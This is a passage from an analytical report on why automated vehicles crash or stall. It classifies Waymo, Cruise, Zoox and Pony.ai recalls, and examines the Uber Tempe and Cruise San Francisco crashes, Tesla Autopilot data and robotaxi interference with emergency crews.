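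The car had recognized the officer and acted on the signal, so it didn't simply fail to recognize an object. It may have lost track of the officer (a perception problem) or kept track but treated the instruction as no longer applying (a planning problem). The public descriptions don't have enough detail to show which happened.

### Recalls by other developers

Pony.ai, Cruise and Zoox filed at least nine recalls of automated driving systems between 2022 and 2025. None of the stated defects is a failure to recognize a rare object.

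Pony.ai recalled three vehicles in March 2022. One of its cars had hit a center divider and a street sign in Fremont, California, after a diagnostic check raised a false alarm and shut the automated system down.

Cruise recalled its software in September 2022 after a crash during an unprotected left turn, and said the software had wrongly predicted the other car's path. Its April 2023 recall came after a robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The software had identified the bus but based its prediction of the rear section's movement on the front section, which was out of view, and the car braked too late. A November 2023 recall concerned how Cruise's cars behaved after a crash, and an August 2024 recall concerned unexpected hard braking.

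By Cruise's account, the car that drove into the back of a bus had detected the bus but wrongly predicted its movement. To an outside observer, the crash could look like a failure to detect the bus.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed four recalls in 2025. One early in the year was for unexpected hard braking. In May it filed two more. One followed a collision in Las Vegas, which Zoox said happened because its vehicle wrongly predicted how another car would move. The other was filed because its vehicles could start moving after a collision while a person was still beside them. In December Zoox recalled its software because its vehicles could cross the center line near intersections or block crosswalks.

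### How many recalls blame recognition

The table classifies all 17 recalls. "Unclear" means that the stated defect fits more than one answer.

| Recall | Was the object or situation rare? | Was it recognized? | Which function failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 24E-013, towed pickup | Yes | Apparently | Prediction |
| Waymo 24E-049, utility pole | No | Detected, but its danger misjudged | Perception, with a gap in the map |
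| Waymo 25E-034, gates and chains | Chains yes, gates unclear | Unclear | Perception or response |
| Waymo 25E-084, school buses | No | Yes | Prediction, then planning |
| Waymo 26E-026, flood water | Yes | Yes | Planning |
| Waymo 26E-035, freeway work zones | Unclear | No in six events, unclear in seven | Perception, planning or both |
| Waymo 26E-086, closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Not properly | Perception and planning |
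| Waymo, manual traffic control (2026) | Unclear | At first | Unclear |
| Pony.ai, system shutdown (2022) | No | Not at issue | Diagnostic software |
| Cruise, left turn (2022) | No | Yes | Prediction |
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | No | Yes | Prediction |
| Cruise, behavior after a crash (2023) | Yes | Unclear | Response after a crash |
| Cruise, hard braking (2024) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
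| Zoox, hard braking (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zoox, Las Vegas collision (2025) | No | Yes | Prediction |
| Zoox, movement after a collision (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Response after a crash |
| Zoox, crossing the center line (2025) | No | Not at issue | Planning |

No recall meets a strict rule that counts only cases where the company blames nothing but a failure to detect or recognize something. The work-zone recall comes closest, because Waymo attributes the Phoenix events entirely to non-recognition, but its filing also lists wrong priorities as a cause.

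A loose rule counts a recall if the filing states a recognition failure as a cause or possible cause. Four of Waymo's eight recalls meet it, those involving the pole, the gates and chains, the work zones and the closed lanes. Including the closed-lane recall depends on the wording that Wilkins quotes. None of the other developers' recalls clearly meets the rule, so the count for all 17 is also four, or 24 percent. Five other recalls in the table are too vague to rule out a recognition failure. If all five involved one, the count would rise to nine of 17.

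The same evidence more strongly supports prediction as a cause. Prediction is the main stated cause in five recalls, and in four of those it is the only function named as a cause.

### Counting events instead of recalls

Counting each recall once gives the single flood event the same weight as the 16 collisions with gates and chains. Counting the events described in Waymo's reports instead changes the result considerably. There are at least 58: two contacts with the pickup, one with the pole, 16 with gates and chains, 13 school bus events (the 12 citations and the earlier one in September), one flood, 13 work-zone entries, 11 closed-lane events and one collision at an intersection with manual traffic control.

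| Unit of counting | Total | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recalls | 8 | 0 | 4 (50%) |
| Recalls by all four developers | 17 | 0 | 4 (24%) |
| Events in Waymo's recalls | 58 | 6 (10%) | 41 (71%) |
| Collisions in Waymo's recalls | 20 | 0 | 17 (85%) |

The six events counted under the strict rule are the missed ramp closures in Phoenix. Under the loose rule, the figure of 85 percent for collisions comes almost entirely from the gates and chains. If Waymo's software had detected those barriers but responded badly, only the collision with the pole would count, and the figure would fall to one in 20.

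These percentages cover all recognition failures, and the share involving rare objects is smaller. Leaving out the pole, an ordinary object, makes little difference. The share drops much more if the cones and signs at freeway closures also count as ordinary. Only the gates and chains then remain, which account for one of Waymo's eight recalls and 16 of its 58 events (28 percent). If gates are ordinary too, only the chains are left, and Waymo doesn't say how many of the 16 collisions involved a chain.

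Another weakness of event counts is that the events are not independent. All cars running the same software release share its faults, so several can enter the same closed ramp in one night. The 13 work-zone entries happened on only three days, and both contacts in the towing recall involved the same pickup. Counting by event therefore gives the most weight to hazards that happen to be on busy routes.

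Even the loose figures are not directly comparable with shares of all reported crashes, because a company rarely has reason to issue a recall when another driver hits its automated vehicle. A closer comparison is with the federal crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. For those crashes, the upper limit for rare objects was 26 to 58 percent, depending on which objects count as rare.

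## What investigations of single crashes found

Recall reports describe a defect in the company's own words, usually without supporting data. Much more detailed records are public for two serious crashes, involving an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023. These records show, often to a tenth of a second, what the software had detected, what it predicted and when it braked. Several things went wrong in each crash, so neither has a single obvious cause, and any one of several changes would probably have prevented the harm.

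### The counterfactual test

Under the counterfactual test, a common way to identify causes, a condition is a cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. When a crash requires several conditions together, each one passes the test, because removing any of them would have prevented the crash. By Waymo's account, its utility pole collision required four conditions together, so all four count as causes under this test.

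Crashes with more than one cause complicate any calculation of shares. If 100 crashes each required both a recognition failure and a planning error, then recognition failures caused 100 percent of the crashes, and so did planning errors. The shares add up to 100 percent only if someone picks one cause per crash.

The test can also miss causes. If a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian and its brakes have also failed, correcting either fault alone would not prevent the crash, so neither qualifies as a cause.

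### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. The road was dry and lit, and a test operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data that Uber provided:

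| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software labeled her | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travels along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
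| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travels along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | Detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until the crash but failed to predict her path.

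To predict an object's path, the system combined its previous positions with a typical goal for its class. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. Each time the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's previous positions. The system assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it assumed they would stay where they were. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the system repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

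Uber's braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. The company defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second. Uber intended this delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms and to let the operator take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, which was no longer possible.

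Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the SUV about 22 meters from the woman when the delay began. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The difference is small because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase. After the crash, Uber raised that limit to 20 meters per second cubed. Immediate braking under the new limit would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph.

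The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the result is somewhat optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard 2017 Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably,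 so an ordinary production car could evidently detect a person with a bicycle.

These are the main conditions behind the crash, with the likely effect of changing each one alone:

| Condition | Likely effect of changing it |
|---|---|
| The software never labeled her a pedestrian | Probably prevents the crash, because the system could predict a crossing from the speed of a consistently labeled pedestrian |
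| It discarded her previous positions when the label changed | Probably prevents the crash, because her movement across the lanes would have been clear |
| It suppressed and limited emergency braking | Reduces the impact speed |
| Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Prevents the crash in 17 of 20 simulations |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Probably prevents the crash or makes it less severe |
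| The pedestrian crossed in front of an approaching car | Prevents the crash |

The first two rows are judgments, since nobody has published a test of either change alone. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. That version labeled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted she would cross and braked in time. But Uber had changed several functions by then, so the simulation doesn't show which change was enough.

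### Was the pedestrian in Tempe a rare object?

Pedestrians are among the most ordinary road users, but this pedestrian had a bicycle at her side, which may have made her an unusual input for the software. That would explain why the software kept switching her label between bicycle, vehicle and unknown object. The setting was also somewhat unusual, because the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

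Uber's test fleet had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorized dummies to train operators for such crossings. Three months after the crash, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in a day on a 500-foot stretch of the road, although a nearby concert may have raised the number.

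Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The crash is therefore best described as the result of a design omission involving an ordinary road user. Under the definitions used here, it also includes a recognition failure, because the software mislabeled the pedestrian, but it doesn't belong in the rare-object count unless one considers a pedestrian with a bicycle unusual in appearance.

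The NTSB report is not entirely consistent about why the system mislabeled the pedestrian. According to one passage, the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing without a crosswalk. According to another, it could identify pedestrians in such places but did not assign them the goal of crossing. If the first is right, an unusual location kept the software from recognizing a familiar object, which Schmidt and colleagues would call a corner case. If the second is right, the location affected only the prediction, and the labeling failed for some other reason.

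The Tempe crash also shows a weakness in the rule that attributes a failure to recognition when the forecast was wrong only because the label was wrong. In Tempe, the forecast depended on both the label and a separate decision to discard the tracking history. Software that labeled the pedestrian a bicycle throughout, but kept her earlier positions, might still have predicted that she was crossing.

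Uber's other records contain little sign of rare objects. Its test vehicles had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. In the one clear candidate for a rare-object crash, a test vehicle struck a bent bollard that stuck out into the travel lane.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco: the first impact

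On the night of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published a redacted version, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two documents. He recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

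The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. She first crossed the robotaxi's lane, and the software predicted that she would be out of it by the time the car arrived. The car therefore kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she was in front of it. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that California law required the car to slow down.

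She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's own impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan already indicated a possible collision, but its software didn't account for one. At 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, the Nissan hit her. About 0.9 seconds later, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably.

The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and after that the car was reacting to an unidentified obstacle in the road.

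Cruise said in its public summary that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided, and that it then "unavoidably struck her". The first statement fits the timeline but covers only the period before tracking failed. The second conflicts with Exponent's finding that immediate braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her. A human driver probably could not have reacted in 0.78 seconds, but Exponent acknowledged that some drivers would have braked or swerved earlier because of what was happening in the next lane.

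This first impact would have been prevented if the Nissan's driver had stopped or the pedestrian had waited for the signal. The robotaxi would also have prevented it by slowing when its predictions showed a collision developing beside it, or by braking half a second sooner. It isn't clear how much of that half-second delay came from losing track of the pedestrian and how much from the software's response to an unidentified obstacle.

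The law firm's report used the counterfactual test to emphasize only one of these conditions, stating that the accident would not have happened "but for" the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true, but objects that automated vehicles will regularly face dangerous events that other people start and need to respond reasonably to most of them.

### How the robotaxi came to drag her

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

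Cruise had designed its cars to stay put after some collisions and pull out of traffic after others. According to NHTSA's recall file, the choice depended on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In this case the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, which contributed to a wrong estimate of her position.

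The error led the car to pull over. A mapping error also contributed, because the software didn't register that the car was already in the outermost lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists both errors and a third, the failure to detect where the woman was.

A side camera also had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. One wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement. The software treated this as a problem with the car's motion and stopped the car, still without recognizing that someone was underneath. Without that reaction, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

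The dragging is the clearest documented case here of a recognition failure caused by rarity. People are familiar objects, but a person underneath the car is extremely unusual, and the system failed to recognize her even though her legs were visible on camera. Cruise's chief executive internally described the whole event as an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case". That fits the dragging better than the first impact, where the software had tracked an ordinary pedestrian in a crosswalk for more than half a minute.

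Correct classification of the impact would have kept the car still and prevented the dragging, but so would a rule that the car must wait for remote staff after hitting an unidentified object. Remote assistance connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

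Cruise's remedy changed how its cars respond after a crash. According to NHTSA (2025), the company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on October 2. The agency also reviewed 1,113 Cruise reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and in all five the car took evasive action. The cars had therefore detected something each time, although the October crash shows that a car can brake for an obstacle without identifying it as a person.

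### A delivery robot in Los Angeles

On December 27, 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a sidewalk delivery robot at 4 mph. Delivery robots are still uncommon on most streets, but Waymo told TechCrunch that its system had correctly identified this one as an inanimate object and braked hard before contact (*A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles*, 2024).

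In the federal filing, which Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9560* (2025) reproduces, Waymo wrote that the robot was crossing against a "do not cross" signal. The robot stopped partway, the robotaxi began its turn, and the robot then started moving again. If that account is right, the main failure was in prediction or planning, since the car turned as if the robot would stay put or keep clear.

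"Inanimate object" is a broad label, however. It also covers things that can't move by themselves, such as trash cans. If the software had no more specific label for the robot, it may have missed the property that mattered, the robot's ability to move. In that case, the collision would count as a recognition failure. Waymo hasn't said whether the software identified the robot as able to move.

The robot entered the crosswalk against the signal and restarted at the wrong moment, and the Waymo began turning before the crosswalk was clear. Changing any one of these would have prevented the collision. The remote supervisor who was controlling the robot at the time could also have prevented it. According to the federal filing, both machines were damaged, but TechCrunch reported that neither was.

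### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars waiting at a stop sign and hurried across the road between two of them. The robotaxi was approaching from the opposite direction at 17 mph, in daylight and clear weather.

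NHTSA, which is conducting its own investigation, noted several double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children nearby. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

Nothing published so far suggests that the software failed to recognize the child. Waymo said the system detected her and slowed the car from 17 mph to about 6 mph before hitting her, according to The Washington Times (2026). The company's model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. The comparison is reasonable if both drivers approach at the same speed, but it doesn't consider whether a careful driver would have been going slower past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

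A lower speed might have prevented the crash. The 15-mph school zone ended about 40 feet from the crash site, where the limit was 25 mph. Stopping distance increases with the square of speed, so if Waymo's figures are right and the braking was constant, a car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped just short of the child. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that investigators found no evidence of speeding. Attribution therefore depends on whether the planning software should have chosen a speed well below the limit.

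The crash happened because a child ran out from between stopped cars while a robotaxi was passing too fast to stop in the space available. Slower driving or a clear view would probably have prevented it. Better classification would not have helped if the software identified her as soon as she came into view.

### Tesla's Autopilot and hazards in plain view

NHTSA's largest detailed review of crashes concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance (Level 2) system. It covers many more crashes than the Tempe and San Francisco investigations but has far less internal data on each one.

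NHTSA examined 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. It set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 (45 percent) of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Another 145 happened on slippery roads, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automated steering.

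For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of the hazards were visible for at least five seconds. Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* describes one of them, a stopped school bus in North Carolina in March 2023. A Model Y hit a teenager at highway speed as he was getting off the bus. An earlier stage of the investigation focused on crashes with emergency vehicles. In the crashes with available video, drivers should have been able to see those vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022).

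These results make it unlikely that most of the crashes involved hazards that were hard to see or appeared suddenly. They don't establish how many of the hazards were ordinary, because NHTSA's category combines vehicles with other obstacles. Even a familiar object can be in an unusual setting, such as a fire truck parked across a highway lane. The analysis also measures visibility to a person, so it can't show whether Autopilot missed a hazard or detected it but didn't brake.

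For the 211 Tesla crashes to happen, the system had to fail to respond and the driver had to fail to step in. NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers engaged, so it sorted the crashes by what an attentive driver could have done. An engineer studying object detection could have sorted the same crashes by what the cameras missed.

### How the choice of cause changes the count

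The table applies the counterfactual test to the automated-driving crashes, with the impact and the dragging in the Cruise crash listed as separate events. Each entry is a judgment about whether better performance by that function, with everything else unchanged, would have prevented the event.

| Event | Recognition | Prediction | Planning or response | People outside the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
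| Uber, Tempe | Probably | Probably | Not by lifting the braking delay alone | Operator, pedestrian |
| Cruise, first impact | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | Nissan driver, pedestrian |
| Cruise, dragging | Probably | No | Yes | Nissan driver, pedestrian |
| Waymo, delivery robot | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Robot's supervisor |
| Waymo, Santa Monica | No sign of it | Unclear | Possibly | Child |

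Each of the five events has at least two plausible causes, and a person could have prevented each one. Assigning a single cause to each event therefore requires a rule. If the rule is to choose the first software error, the Tempe crash was a recognition failure, because the software applied the wrong label 5.6 seconds before impact. If the rule is to choose the last realistic chance to avoid the crash, the cause was the operator. Choosing whatever the company fixed afterward doesn't identify a single cause, because Uber changed its prediction, braking and operator supervision.

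The number of rare-object recognition failures varies just as much. It is zero if the dragging counts as a planning error because the car moved off without waiting for help, and one if it counts as a failure to recognize a person under the car. It rises to three if the bicycle also made the Tempe pedestrian a rare object and "inanimate object" was the wrong label for a delivery robot. This range comes almost entirely from labeling decisions, not from missing crash reports. The five events were chosen for their detailed records, so they can't show what share of all automated driving failures involve rare objects.

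## Robotaxi stalls at emergency scenes and in unusual road situations

Any count of automated driving failures should include stalls, because a vehicle that can't interpret something may stop in the road instead of hitting it, so the failure doesn't appear in crash data.

Robotaxis also stall for reasons other than unrecognized objects. They have blocked streets because there was no room to pass a fire engine, because a passenger had fallen asleep, and because remote staff couldn't move the car. The most detailed public records are fire department reports from San Francisco in 2023. In about 8 percent of the events they describe, a vehicle drove into, over or onto something unusual, such as a fire hose or a fallen wire, but the reports don't establish why.

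### From uncertainty to retrieval

A stall usually begins when the software isn't confident enough to proceed, so the car slows or stops and asks a person at the company for help. Under SAE's definitions, which the California DMV adopted for its 2026 rules, a remote assistant gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. A remote driver operates the car from a distance. If advice doesn't get the car moving, someone has to drive it remotely or go to the scene and take the wheel. US Senator Markey investigated these remote operations and found that companies' policies and standards for the staff vary widely (Markey, 2026).

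The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports show how each stage can go wrong. On April 25, 2023, a Waymo vehicle encountered an oncoming ladder truck on a street with a single lane between parked cars and stopped within 10 feet of it. An officer asked the remote agent to move the car into the driveway beside it. The agent said he understood, but the car did not move, and the truck had to back out and take another street.

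Two weeks later, a Waymo agent told another crew that he couldn't reverse the car and that an employee would have to come. The crew drove around the block instead, and the car then left by itself. On June 7, a Waymo vehicle blocked a fire engine inside its station during a medical call. Getting the car into manual mode took more than eight minutes.

How long a stall lasts depends on the company's remote staff as well as its software. In 2023, both Cruise and Waymo attributed some incidents partly to mistakes by remote advisors, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023).

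### What San Francisco counted in 2023

That presentation, given on August 7, 2023 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, cited almost 600 reported incidents since driverless service began. The city believed the true number was much higher and said neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly. According to SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), the city's reports for that year came from 911 calls, city staff, news media and social media. They covered erratic driving as well as stops, so the total includes more than stalls.

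The fire department's log is smaller but more detailed. By August 7, 2023, the city had counted about 50 written reports of interference that year, and a few days later KALW (2023) reported 55 over six months. The released reports run to August 21. Excluding duplicates and three events from 2022, they describe 65 events in 2023, of which 43 involved Cruise vehicles, 21 Waymo vehicles, and one a vehicle from an unnamed company.

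| What the report describes | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drove into, over or onto a hose, caution tape, a wire or a coned-off area | 5 | 8% |
| Vehicle headed for a hose or work area, or didn't follow a person directing traffic | 10 | 15% |
| Vehicle blocked or nearly hit a fire vehicle on its way to or from a call or station | 27 | 42% |
| Vehicle stopped or maneuvered at an emergency scene in some other way | 23 | 35% |

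Each event appears in the first row that fits. The sorting involves judgment, and a few events could move to another row.

In some of these events, the vehicle kept moving when it should have stopped. On July 13, for example, a Cruise vehicle drove past a ladder truck that was about to back into its station, narrowly missing a firefighter acting as a spotter.

The log also can't show whether the problem was getting worse. In April a chief told supervisors to make sure crews reported these events, and in June the department introduced a dedicated form. More reports over the summer could reflect more driverless cars, more failures or better reporting.

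### What set off the events

These examples cover the main triggers:

| Trigger | Event | What seems to have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire hose | August 21, 2023: a Cruise vehicle drove over a hose at a car fire | Recognition, or a judgment that the hose was safe to cross |
| Caution tape and downed wires | March 21, 2023: two Cruise vehicles drove through tape and into a wire | Probably recognition |
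| Emergency vehicle | April 25, 2023: a Waymo vehicle stopped facing a ladder truck | Planning and remote assistance |
| Hand signals | June 12, 2023: a Cruise vehicle drove toward a fire officer who was stopping traffic | Unclear |
| Dark traffic lights | December 20, 2025: Waymo vehicles waited for confirmation | Remote-assistance capacity |
| Lost connection | December 20, 2025: the power outage also disrupted cellular networks | Possibly communication |
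| Remote-assistance delay | June 7, 2023: a Waymo vehicle blocked a fire engine in its station | Remote assistance and retrieval |

The strongest case of an unrecognized rare object occurred on March 21, 2023. Storm-felled trees had brought down the overhead wires that power San Francisco's trolleybuses, and firefighters closed a block of Clay Street with caution tape and sandwich boards. Two Cruise vehicles drove through the tape and caught a low-hanging wire on their roofs. They continued uphill through a second line of tape, dragging the wire for half a block until its tension stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power to the wire. A fire officer wrote that the vehicles had failed to recognize the wire or that they had hit it.

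The officer couldn't see the software's data, but it's hard to see why the car would have driven into a heavy cable at roof height if it had detected the cable. The city later asked both companies for "better perception of caution tape, cones & wires".

The cause of the hose events is less clear. On June 12, 2022, an automated vehicle stopped completely at water-filled hoses lying across a street, then accelerated over them. At a training drill in April 2023, a Cruise vehicle stopped at a line of traffic cones before driving into the work area and through a stream of water. Both cars had evidently detected something. They may have misidentified it, which would be a recognition failure, or they may have identified it correctly and driven on anyway.

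Hand signals are similarly ambiguous. On June 28, 2023, a firefighter stood in front of a Waymo vehicle to keep it off a hose. The car stopped for him, then crept forward, drove over the wheel chock he had put under its tire, and made a U-turn. It had detected a person but didn't respond to his directions. Waymo's cars still had trouble with directions from officers in 2026, when the company issued a recall over manual traffic control.

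### How many events began with an unrecognized object

The log doesn't support a real estimate, because the reports contain no software data and the firefighters could describe only what they saw. In five of the 65 events, a vehicle drove into, over or onto an unusual object or through a coned-off area. In another ten, a vehicle headed for a hose or work area, or didn't follow a person's directions. Together, these 15 events make up 23 percent of the total.

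Even those 15 events may include several in which the software recognized the object but chose the wrong action. Some of the remaining 50 may have begun with a recognition failure that wasn't visible from outside. A car that stops behind a fire engine for 20 minutes might have recognized the engine and been waiting for it to leave, or been unable to interpret the equipment and people around it.

The log is also a poor sample of stalls in general. Hoses, tape and fallen wires are much more common around fire crews than on ordinary trips, so their share of all robotaxi stalls is probably lower than their share of these 65 events.

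### The December 2025 power outage

A power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, caused many robotaxis to stall at once. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in the article, a Waymo car was "not able to detect traffic lights".

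Waymo said its cars recognized the dark traffic signals but sent more requests for confirmation than remote staff could answer promptly. It had introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked during smaller outages.

Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute (the figures are invented). Cars rarely wait long at 30 requests a minute, but at 60 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 stopped cars are waiting for an answer, even though the software recognizes the dark traffic signals as well as it did at the start. The next car to ask will wait 15 minutes.

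Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so certain cars had to move before the rest could. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

The outage therefore involved an unusual situation and too little remote-assistance capacity, but probably not an unrecognized object. Waymo's explanation is plausible, since its cars did cross thousands of dark traffic signals that day. But this is the company's own account, in which Waymo doesn't specify what uncertainty triggered the software's requests for confirmation. Police were directing traffic at some intersections, so some requests may have been about officers' hand signals.

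Lost connections may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic signals. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. San Francisco officials had warned in October 2023 that power and cellular outages could stop many driverless cars at once.

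Waymo paused its service during the outage, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began updating the software to give cars information about regional outages and have them cross dark intersections "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures. The software change is further evidence that the signals themselves weren't the problem, since it adds context instead of training the cars to recognize a new object. If the update leads cars to request help less often, it should prevent similar backlogs but will also leave more decisions to the software alone.

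The effect on emergency services is only partly documented. At a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, Waymo wouldn't say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A commission judge then asked for the number and length of the stoppages in writing. San Francisco's filing cites stoppage data from Waymo, three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, and long waits for 911 dispatchers. The city adds that its records can't provide a comprehensive view.

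### Reports from other places in 2026

By 2026 the problem had spread beyond San Francisco. On July 8, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about interference with emergency crews, which it described as "a clear pattern" over several months. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the letter was plainly aimed at Waymo, which then operated driverless vehicles in 11 US cities.

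NHTSA said it had documented "multiple instances" of vehicles driving into emergency scenes. Other vehicles had obstructed ambulances and fire crews, or had failed to "recognize and respond to" signs of an emergency such as smoke, flares, flashing lights and cones. The agency called this inability a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The term fits the distinction Fu and colleagues draw between insufficiencies and faults, because a car can drive into a fire scene without any component failing.

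The letter is the clearest official statement that recognition is part of the problem. It supports the view that robotaxis sometimes fail to recognize emergency scenes, but it doesn't show how often. "Multiple instances" isn't a count, and "recognize and respond" doesn't separate failures to recognize a scene from failures to respond to it.

A DoorDash delivery robot had similar trouble in June 2026, when it entered the scene of a police SWAT operation in Chandler, Arizona, and didn't leave when ordered to, according to KJZZ's *U.S. agency wants developers to prevent automated vehicles from interfering* (2026). This event doesn't belong in the robotaxi count.

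### Obstruction or caution

Cities and fire departments consider blocked streets a safety problem. San Francisco told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in a minute. After the CPUC approved citywide service for Cruise in August 2023, the city asked it to suspend the decision, arguing that the CPUC had already acknowledged that the cars interfered with public safety.

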